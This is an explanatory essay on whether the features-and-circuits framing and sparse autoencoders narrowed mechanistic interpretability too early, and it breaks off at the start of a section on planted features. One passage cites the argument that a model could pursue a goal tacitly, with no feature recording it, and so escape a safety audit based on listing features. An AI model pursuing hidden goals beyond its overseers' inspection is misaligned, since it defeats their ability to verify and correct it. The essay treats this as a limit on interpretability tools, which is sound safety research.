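# Did the features-and-circuits framing narrow mechanistic interpretability too early?

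## What the features-and-circuits framing says, and what "too early" would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network by finding the parts it computes with and working out what each part does. It is needed because developers write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, but nobody writes the steps that the finished network follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats recovering those steps as reverse engineering, which means breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them, as one might with an engine or a piece of software.

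The later steps depend on the choice of parts, and it is not obvious what the parts of a neural network are. From 2020, much of the field took them to be features and circuits. Features are properties of the input that the network represents as directions in a space of internal states. Circuits are groups of features together with the connections that carry out some computation. From about 2023, researchers extracted features mainly with one tool, the sparse autoencoder. Critics, including some who use the tool, have asked whether the field settled on this framing before the evidence supported it.

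### Activations, weights and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation, which the next layer turns into another list. Numbers called weights determine how each layer does this. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, whereas the activations vary. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the incoming numbers and applies a nonlinear function to each sum, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each resulting number is the output of one neuron.

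An activation, such as a list of 4,000 numbers, can also be treated as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of neurons. With only two neurons, the activation (3, 1) has a component of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A single neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along one axis.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one activation vector for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Attention heads move information between positions. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which contain the neurons, work on one position at a time.

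The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. As *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains, one could rotate the whole space, apply the reverse rotation to the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. Neurons look like better candidates for natural parts because the ReLU acts on each of them separately. The features-and-circuits framing began as an attempt to treat neurons as the model's natural parts.

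### Three speculative claims about image networks

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) stated the framing as three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, often to single neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The team, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and took its examples from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories.

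The support for these claims was uneven. The best-supported features were a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own angle, for which the team offered seven lines of evidence. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons showed curves. Photographs that excited it contained curves at the expected angle, and when the team rotated a photograph, the response passed to the next detector in the family. The team also wrote a set of weights by hand from their understanding of the circuit, and these largely reproduced the original neurons' behaviour. Their examples of circuits included a car detector that draws on window features at the top of its visual field and wheel features at the bottom. For universality, they reported that a couple of low-level features recur in several vision networks, and they described this evidence as "anecdotal". None of these demonstrations involved a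 language model.

Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form roughly as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also offered their claims as normative ones, about how it is useful to study networks. Researchers can follow a working rule, and keep publishing papers that use it, without believing the empirical claim behind it.

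They wanted a shared rule because, as they saw it, interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study, what methods to use, or how to judge the results. Borrowing from Thomas Kuhn's history of scientific revolutions, they described the field as close to "pre-paradigmatic" and relayed his point that people in such a field struggle to be productive.

### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

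Neurons turned out to be poor units of analysis. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the team found no property that all three share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits harder to read because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

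The car detector offered a clue to the cause. In the next layer, the network had no comparable neuron for cars and spread the car signal over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They guessed that because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, the network can store both in the same neurons, tell them apart later, and save neurons for other work.

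Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turned the guess into an experiment. They made up data in which each input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

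Here $h$ is the compressed activation, and $W$ is a weight matrix whose $i$-th column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Its transpose reads the features back, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, averaged over inputs, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Let $W = [1, -1]$, so the network stores the single number $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is present, $h$ is positive, the first output recovers the feature exactly, and the ReLU sets the second output to zero. If only the second is present, the reverse happens. If both are present at full strength, they cancel and both outputs are zero.

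*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when it is better for two features to share a dimension. Suppose each feature is on with probability $p$ and otherwise off. Sharing the dimension gives an expected total error of $2p^2$, since it fails only when both features are on. Keeping one feature and discarding the other gives an expected error of $p$. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.05$ it cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005. The ReLU is essential to this result, because a purely linear readout can never account for more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

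Such solutions also emerged from training. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. On dense data, the network represented the two most important features in one dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, the network stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative offset can cancel that leakage, and the ReLU sets the negative readings on the two far corners to zero. Without a ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

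Superposition thus occurs in small networks and could explain polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In a counterexample from Shi and colleagues, two features each align with their own neuron. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the feature directions are still at right angles and do not overlap. The toy data also had the framing's main premises built in, since Elhage and colleagues generated a definite list of sparse features and trained the network to store them. The experiment shows how a network stores such a list, but it does not establish whether a language model's internal states consist of one. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

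"Toy Models of Superposition" considered three definitions of "feature": any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. The paper was written with the last definition in mind, but it called that definition slightly circular and said it was "probably important to not prematurely attach to a definition".

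### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

If a network stores features in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to separate them. Elhage and colleagues listed three options: train networks without superposition, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary network after training, or combine the two by training networks whose features are easier to find. An early attempt at the first option used a special activation function. It produced more neurons with a single meaning but, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, made other neurons harder to interpret. Mathematicians and neuroscientists had studied a version of the second option for decades under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of a study that Anthropic first published in 2024, credits the toy models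 with prompting the effort to apply dictionary learning to language models.

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a large one. Let $a$ be an activation. The SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ea + c), \qquad \hat a = Dz + d$$

and training minimises, on average over a large sample of activations,

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

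The matrix $E$ and offset $c$ turn the activation into a long list $z$, which usually has many times more entries than $a$. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation strength of one latent. The matrix $D$ is the dictionary: its $i$-th column is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, and $d$ is another offset. The result $\hat a$ is the reconstruction. The first term of the objective measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty. It charges for the total strength of all latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily this counts. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. (Researchers hold the columns of $D$ to a fixed length, or weight the penalty by it. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the columns to match.)

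The dictionary is trained without labels. Afterward, a researcher looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and tries to name what they share. The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers turned up its activation, the model steered its answers toward the bridge. A latent is only a candidate feature until a test like this supports it, and one success does not validate the millions of other latents in the dictionary.

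Researchers use two further tools to study circuits. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to imitate what a layer does to its input, using a few active latents at a time. An attribution graph is a diagram for a single input. Its nodes are active latents, usually from transcoders, and its arrows show how strongly each latent contributes to later latents and to the output.

### Five assumptions

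The SAE objective combines several assumptions about networks that papers often treat as one. These assumptions are logically separate, so evidence against one does not necessarily count against the others.

Linearity is the assumption, written as $Dz$ in the formula, that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage and colleagues distinguish it from the broader idea of decomposability, which requires only that the activation break down into separately understandable pieces. In an example from their appendix, a network could store two numbers between 0 and 1 in a single number by rounding down the first to one decimal digit and putting the second in the digits after it. For instance, 0.73 and 0.4 would become 0.74, which contains both pieces even though no direction corresponds to either.

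"Linear" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three: a linear classifier can tell the values of a concept apart; a change in the concept always moves the activation along the same direction; and the vectors for simple concepts add up to the vectors for compound ones. A successful linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property, establishes only the first. Addition also does not preserve order. As Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, a plain sum of vectors for the numbers 2, 1 and 7 is the same as the sum for 2, 7 and 1. Giving every pairing of number and position its own vector fixes this, but then the list of features grows quickly and no longer shows that "7 in second place" and "7 in third place" have anything in common.

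One-dimensionality is the assumption that each feature is a single quantity along a single direction. *Zoom In* includes this assumption in its glossary, which defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input". A representation can be linear in a looser sense and still violate the assumption. For example, some language models place the days of the week around a circle, so the day occupies a plane, and neither axis of the plane means anything alone. An SAE can still reconstruct the circle by using one latent for each stretch of it, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that the underlying feature has one dimension.

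Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. Shi and colleagues describe three features represented as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The toy network's readout recovers a single active feature perfectly, but when all three are equally active they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input. In an SAE, though, the penalty imposes sparsity whether or not the network has it. When an SAE describes an activation with a few dozen latents, that number reflects the penalty weight $\lambda$ at least as much as the network.

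The framing assumes a unique set of units, meaning one correct list of features to find. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the intuition with "cat" and "car", which seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures, even though either pair stores the same information. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, shows how this intuition can fail. He imagines a model that represents coloured shapes, with three possible colours and three possible shapes. Six directions are enough to describe it, but an SAE with spare capacity may learn nine, one for each combination. He also asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds. If such questions have no correct answer, what counts as a feature depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary.

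The last assumption is that activations are the right thing to decompose. The SAE objective includes neither the network's weights nor its output, so an SAE would learn the same dictionary even if the next layer ignored half of the directions in it. This is a shift from 2020, when Olah and colleagues read algorithms directly off the weights. Elhage and colleagues justified starting with features on the grounds that weights generally make sense only once one understands the features they connect. Smith suggests that this order may be wrong, and that circuits may be the primary objects, with features sometimes only a residue of them. Parameter decomposition methods, which split the weights into components, are based on a similar idea.

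Smith adds another belief that often accompanies these, the "monosemanticity assumption" that each unit has a meaning a person can grasp in isolation. Researchers rely on it whenever they grade latents by looking at the text that activates them. A program's loop counter is a valid internal variable, but someone who saw only the program's inputs would struggle to say what it stands for.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

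The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. Smith pointed out that it has two readings. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) words them, the strong form holds that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, and the weak form that they represent some of them this way.

One clear counterexample refutes the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several, including the circular weekdays. The weak form already has considerable support, and hardly anything could refute it, because a failed search for one direction doesn't show that the next will fail. Researchers can also respond to a failed search by redefining the feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes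 for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or the opponent reached 99%. This was a real discovery about how the model encodes the board, but it also means that researchers can always attribute a negative result to a wrong choice of feature. In a comment under his essay, Smith called the retreat to a vaguer definition of "feature" a common move.

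Perhaps few researchers defend the strong form outright, but some of the field's ambitions need it. Elhage and colleagues hoped to list every feature in a model, as a step toward showing that certain harmful mechanisms are absent from it. A partial list could not show that. Smith argued that such plans commit researchers to the strong form, whether or not they would say they hold it. Lee and colleagues classified many other papers as invoking the hypothesis mainly to justify a linear tool. How much of the hypothesis those papers need depends on how they use the tool. Steering a model along one direction, for example, requires only that this direction exist.

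### What "too early" would mean

The charge that this framing narrowed the field too early combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

The historical claim is that researchers concentrated on the framing. Smith wrote in 2024 that the search for linear features had quickly become the "dominant paradigm" and was absorbing a large share of the field's people and resources. A count of papers, projects or staff could confirm or correct this insider's account, but it would need careful interpretation. Lee and colleagues found the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2 new papers from 2022 and 447 from 2025, but the second figure includes papers that attack the hypothesis. Lee Sharkey has described the field's history as a series of waves, and if that pattern holds, the concentration may be temporary.

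Another claim is that the assumptions fail in ways that matter. Every scientific model simplifies, and a false assumption does harm only if it leads researchers to miss a mechanism, describe one wrongly, or do worse at a task than they would with another method. Suppose a model does weekday arithmetic by moving around its circle. Seven separate latents, one for each day, might detect the day perfectly well, which is enough for someone who only wants a detector. But someone who wants to know how the model adds three days to Friday could study those latents and never find out. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can read this property" up to "this account predicts what happens under interventions it was not fitted to", and an assumption can be good enough for the lower levels but fail at the highest.

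The remaining claim is that what people knew at the time justified spreading effort more widely. Later counterexamples cannot settle this by themselves. Olah and colleagues argued that there is value in stating a strong claim that may prove false, and a shared bet can be the quickest way to learn that it is wrong. But the founding papers contained explicit warnings, and by 2022 Elhage and colleagues had described nonlinear storage, raised the question of multidimensional features, and named two alternatives to decomposing a finished network. They also expected all three approaches to look very difficult in large language models. The case for spreading effort more widely therefore depends on how promising the neglected approaches looked between 2022 and 2024, compared with what another SAE project could be expected to add.

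## Arguments from theory for and against the assumptions

Researchers can raise some objections to the framing without a new experiment, by working out what an SAE would return if one of its assumptions were false and whether anyone reading its output would notice. They could have made most of these arguments once the toy models of 2022 existed, so the arguments are relevant to what researchers could have known before the field settled on the framing.

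### Knowledge that no feature stores

In his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith argued against the view that a large enough catalogue of features, each with its own direction and plain meaning, would describe a model completely. One of his arguments comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A spreadsheet represents a sum explicitly, in a particular cell. A system represents knowledge tacitly if it behaves as though it has that knowledge, but no part of it stands for that knowledge. Some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a chess player consults a mental picture of the board. Something must still choose a move from the picture, which is about as hard as choosing one from the real board. If that required a second picture, the regress would never end, so at some point a mechanism must produce the move without consulting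 another picture.

Smith's example from AI is the chess program AlphaZero, which may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. A variable in the program records the decision, but the reasons for it exist only in the search as a whole. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and he uses the example only to show that a system can work this way. That possibility matters for the plan to make a model safe by listing its features. A bacterium behaves as though it were trying to spread its genes, but it doesn't represent that goal anywhere. A model could pursue a goal in the same way, and a complete catalogue of its features would then omit that goal.

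The argument also implies a limit on what researchers can learn from the features they do find. A latent that activates on Arabic text shows that the model distinguishes Arabic, but researchers could give the same label to a latent that only detects Arabic letters and to one that depends on grammar. A bigger dictionary does not necessarily help. Smith, citing Leo Gao of OpenAI, notes that an SAE of unlimited width could learn one latent for every data point, which would reduce the error to zero without explaining anything.

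When a reader asked in the comments what could count against the strong hypothesis, Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that does not fit the one-direction model would. Another reader suggested that MLP blocks, which are nonlinear, were already an example. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, and said that the toy models had led people to see MLPs as working approximately on linear features, with everything else acting as noise. He added that the strong hypothesis seems to imply that SAEs of the right size will converge on one true set of features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title.

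Tacit knowledge is a good argument against the claim that a catalogue of features is complete. The argument does not show how much of a language model's computation is tacit, and that share could be small. Smith also accepted that explicit features may be enough to find examples of worrying behaviour, as opposed to proving that there is none.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

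A second critique is that even if the model has features, an SAE may not find them. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguished features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations give the shortest description of the vectors at a layer, while features of the model make its computation as a whole simplest to describe, with the fewest connections between them. An SAE trained on a single layer looks for features of the activations. The post gives four examples of how the two kinds can differ.

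In one example, a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but it computes with them as if they were unrelated. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve, even though the network never uses this fact about the data. In another example, the activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents will cut the curve into 500 short pieces, while the network itself may work with 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely where the output depends on small differences. Researchers cannot tell from the activations which parts of the curve have this effect on the output.

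The third example is a smaller version of Smith's coloured shapes. The network stores a colour (blue or red) and a shape (square or circle), and its later layers use the two separately. Either description needs four latents, one for each colour and shape or one for each combination, so the sparsity penalty determines which one the SAE learns. If the directions for colour and shape have length 1 and are at right angles, the penalty for a blue square is 2 as "blue" plus "square", but only √2, about 1.41, as a single latent, so the SAE will learn the combinations.

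In the fourth example, ten neurons jointly approximate the function $x^2$. The next layer reads one direction in their ten-dimensional space, and the other nine are by-products of the calculation. A commenter who tried the example found two dominant directions in the activations. This is expected if the neurons have no offsets, because all positive inputs then produce multiples of one vector and all negative inputs produce multiples of another. The direction that the next layer reads does not stand out. The commenter recovered it from the gradient, which measures how the output changes as the activations change and so depends on the next layer. With ten neurons, a researcher could instead look at the output weights. That would not work for another layer Chughtai and Bushnaq describe, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in superposition.

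One reader replied that researchers can test a candidate feature by intervening on it. If changing the feature has no effect on the output, it probably belongs to the data rather than the model. Defenders of the post agreed that this gives some evidence, but said that researchers also need to know what the output should do after the change, and that confirming features one at a time is not ambitious enough. Another reader argued that the wrong grouping does little harm. If everything red is either a red square or a red circle, and each has its own latent, then adding the effects of the two latents gives the effect of red. Defenders answered that the same argument would justify using neurons, since neurons describe the activations without error and every feature is some combination of them, so the whole task is to find the right grouping.

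In the case of combinations, the bias depends on how many features are active.

Suppose two groups of features each have $k$ active members. Describing the features separately takes $2k$ active latents, and describing every pair across the groups takes $k^2$. Pairs are sparser when each group has one active member (1 latent instead of 2), but separate features are sparser when each has three (6 instead of 9). Because SAEs are trained to favor sparse descriptions, they will not always learn combinations. Chughtai and Bushnaq made this point themselves, and added that the model may not use the sparser description.

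The post proposed three remedies: better guesses about how models organise computation, methods that use several layers at once, and methods that decompose the weights. Transcoders go some way toward the second, but a reader pointed out that if a layer merely rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve, a transcoder will still cut the curve into pieces. Another commenter observed that weights can also be insufficient, because someone who does not know what A and B are cannot tell from the weights of a classifier that separates them whether it is safe, and needs activations on real inputs to find out what they are. A reply from the post's side agreed that it contained no knockdown argument, which was why the title included "may be". The post's examples show that activations from one layer can be insufficient, but not how often real models resemble the examples.

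### What each SAE architecture can isolate

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that each sparse autoencoder design makes its own assumptions about how concepts are arranged. In their analysis, a latent can stand for one concept only if the region of activation space where it is active contains that concept's activations and excludes those of other concepts. The encoder's design determines what shapes this region can take, and therefore which concepts a single latent can isolate.

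| Design | How it selects active latents | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Each latent whose weighted sum is above zero | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Each latent whose weighted sum passes a learned threshold | The same |
| TopK | The $k$ latents with the largest sums | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of dimensions |
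| SpaDE | Latents whose stored example points lie closest to the activation | Distance separates concepts |

A concept can satisfy the linear representation hypothesis and still violate the first assumption. Suppose that along one direction, concept A appears at strength 1, concept B at strength 3, and all other inputs at 0. A ReLU latent activates on every input on one side of a threshold. No threshold puts 1 on one side and both 0 and 3 on the other, so no single latent can isolate A. So even if networks store concepts as directions, a ReLU SAE may not be the right tool to extract them.

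Hindupur and colleagues tested the predictions on artificial data, with clusters of points standing in for concepts. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent activates on all of a concept's examples and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate and no more than 0.5 on one that it could not. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs used more latents for the larger clusters. SpaDE, which the team designed to address both problems, scored 1 on both clusters in the first test and adapted well in the second. Its latents were also the most specific on activations from a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and from the image model DINOv2.

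These tests favoured SpaDE in that their concepts exclude one another, as parts of speech and image classes do, whereas a passage of text can be French, sarcastic and about tax law at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and do not claim that SpaDE is the best design in general. The result also concerns only what a single latent can isolate. Several latents together may still reconstruct a concept that none of them isolates, which is another reason why a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the units are right.

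### The weekday circle, worked through

A small calculation shows how an SAE can succeed by its own standard and miss the structure that matters. Place the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, so that day $j$ (from 0 to 6) is the point

$$a_j = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right)$$

One possible dictionary has seven atoms (dictionary directions of length 1), one pointing at each day. The SAE rebuilds a day by activating that day's atom at strength 1. The error is zero, one latent is active, and the L1 norm (the sum of the activation strengths, which the sparsity penalty is meant to reduce) is 1. A ReLU encoder can do this exactly. If its weights for a day are 2.66 times that day's direction and its offset is −1.66, the latent outputs 1 on that day and 0 on the other six.

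Another dictionary has four atoms, which point right, left, up and down. These also rebuild every day without error, but most days need two of them. For a day at angle $\theta$, their strengths add up to $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$. This sum is 1 for the day that lies on an axis and 1.20, 1.33 or 1.41 for the others, with an average of 1.27. Both dictionaries have zero error, so the seven-atom dictionary has the lower loss because its sparsity penalty is lower. No dictionary can do better than the seven atoms, because the strengths of atoms of length 1 always add up to at least the length of the vector they build. The objective has no penalty for dictionary size, so only a shortage of latents could lead the SAE to learn the smaller dictionary.

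The network could add two days by rotating the plane through two sevenths of a turn, about 103 degrees. This one operation works from any starting day. Described in terms of the seven latents, it becomes seven separate facts: Monday leads to Wednesday, Tuesday to Thursday, and so on. Neither the latents' labels nor their activations show that one rule produces them all. A researcher could rediscover the circle by comparing the seven atoms, since neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and days three apart have one of −0.90. But the researcher would first have to suspect that these seven latents, among perhaps millions, belong together, and would still have to look at the weights to find the rotation.

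A quantity that varies continuously around the circle has no natural number of atoms. With $k$ evenly spaced atoms used one at a time, the error is largest halfway between two neighbouring atoms, at an angle of $\pi/k$ from each, where it is $\sin(\pi/k)$, or 0.43 for 7 atoms and 0.03 for 100. An SAE that can activate two neighbouring atoms at once reconstructs every point exactly, with activations that sum to at most $1/\cos(\pi/k)$, or 1.11 for 7 atoms. The number of "features" on the circle therefore depends on the dictionary and the penalty, and no fact about the network settles it.

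*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) generalises the contrast. A dictionary can capture a curve with a fixed group of atoms whose combinations fill the space around it, as the four do, or with atoms that sample points along it, as the seven do. Either method can reconstruct the curve. We would have to observe real models to learn whether they calculate with days by moving around a circle.

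### Why some constraint is necessary

If these assumptions distort what researchers see, researchers could drop them and use a flexible method to find whatever structure is there. The strongest argument against this comes from work on causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the activation from one run into the other. If that part encodes a variable, the network's output should change as the algorithm's output would if that variable were changed. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which this happens.

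To find the right part, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. They usually restrict it to rotations, which amounts to assuming that the network stores variables linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that a perfect alignment map then exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

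- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's output, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map has then carried out the algorithm itself, so the test provides no information about the network. Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are reasonable for language models, though the third can fail in theory.

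Their experiments also covered networks that could not do the task, which the theorem did not. In one, a small network received four items and had to decide whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are no longer available there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy did not fall, and even untrained networks reached over 80%. In another, language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm chose the name from the order in which the names appeared. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, while the accuracy of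 linear maps rose roughly as the model learned.

The nonlinear map did badly, however, when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as extreme overfitting, and they think generalisation should be central to such tests. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take a similar view from the philosophy of computation. They hold that whether a system implements an algorithm always depends on which class of maps is permitted, and that researchers should choose the class with prediction and generalisation in mind. They also wrote that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although they accepted that some occupy more than one dimension.

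Requiring the map to be linear is not a sufficient safeguard either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no effect. A linear map can select a direction halfway between that neuron and the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping values along this direction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman changes "is" to "are", which makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb's number.

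Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a published benchmark had proposed that it might use a variable for carrying the one. With such a map, they seemed to find this variable. But one of the directions the map used merely distinguished sums with a carry from sums without, and another, at right angles to it, shifted answers by ten. When they removed both directions, accuracy was still 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the team treats this as strong evidence, though not proof, that the model does not use those directions for addition.

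The dilemma is therefore a good reason to have constraints, but they need not be the ones built into an SAE. A rotation can assign a whole plane to the day of the week, so a researcher can keep linearity in this sense without assuming one-dimensionality, sparsity or a unique list of units. Tests on new inputs add a constraint that assumes nothing about geometry.

### Treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis

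In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers treat their unit of explanation, whether a neuron, feature, circuit or something else, as a hypothesis to test. They think researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results, and they recommend checking neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a selective unit should ask whether the rest of the population still carries the information without it, and one who finds a pattern across a population should ask whether a few neurons would suffice.

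They base this on the history of neuroscience, which first explained perception by single cells that respond to things such as faces, then by patterns across many cells, and later by how those patterns change over time. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read out what an animal was doing after excluding every individually selective neuron. Hu and colleagues add further steps: showing that the system uses the information, working out what role each part plays, establishing how the parts depend on one another, and checking what stays the same across conditions. After the last step, the researcher may need to go back and choose a different unit.

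In the weekday example, if the model computes with the plane, rotating an activation by two sevenths of a turn should move the answer by two days from any starting day, including days the researcher did not use to find the plane. A list of seven latents does not by itself imply this. The proposal would have made "features are directions" a claim to test at the start of a project, though it contains no new experiments and gives no guidance on how much effort each candidate unit deserves.

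Zhang and McCoy develop one rival hypothesis in detail. In their account, a network stores pairs of a filler (some content, such as "chef") and a role (a position in a structure, such as "subject"). Each filler has a vector $f$ and each role a vector $r$. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a grid of numbers that represents the pair, and the activation is a linear function of the sum of these grids:

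$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $\otimes$ is the multiplication, and $\mathrm{vec}$ writes the grid as one long list. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can recover the filler in any role. The account thus keeps linearity but adds structure that a flat list lacks. Zhang and McCoy's test sentences, of the form "the actor will see the chef", use 77 occupations and 5 verbs. A flat list needs 159 features for them, one for each word in each position it can take, while the filler-role account needs 82 fillers and 3 roles.

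They derived the weights of linear probes and SAEs from this one equation, without training either on the activations directly. Across six models, the resulting SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average, and their latents matched the known word-and-position concepts at least as well as those of ordinary TopK SAEs. The comparison is uneven because the ordinary SAEs had no access to the concepts. If a filler-role structure also produces activations that SAEs decompose well, the success of SAEs cannot show that a network stores a flat list of features.

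The two accounts do differ on held-out combinations. Zhang and McCoy fitted their equation to data with some filler-role pairs missing, and it still approximated the activations for those pairs, which could not be predicted from a list of unrelated entries. So far the evidence comes from six-item number sequences and sentences with a single fixed pattern, and Zhang and McCoy specified the roles by hand. The equation explained over 60% of the variance in the language models, compared with over 90% in models built to produce sentence embeddings. Ordinary text has no fixed template, so someone would first have to discover the roles.

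## Experiments with a known answer, a random control or a repeated run

Theory can show how an SAE might return the wrong units, but not whether a particular SAE has done so. This is hard to check on a real language model because nobody has the correct list of features to compare with the SAE's dictionary. Researchers therefore plant features themselves and check whether an SAE finds them, run the same analysis on a random control, or train the same SAE twice and compare the results.

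### Planted features

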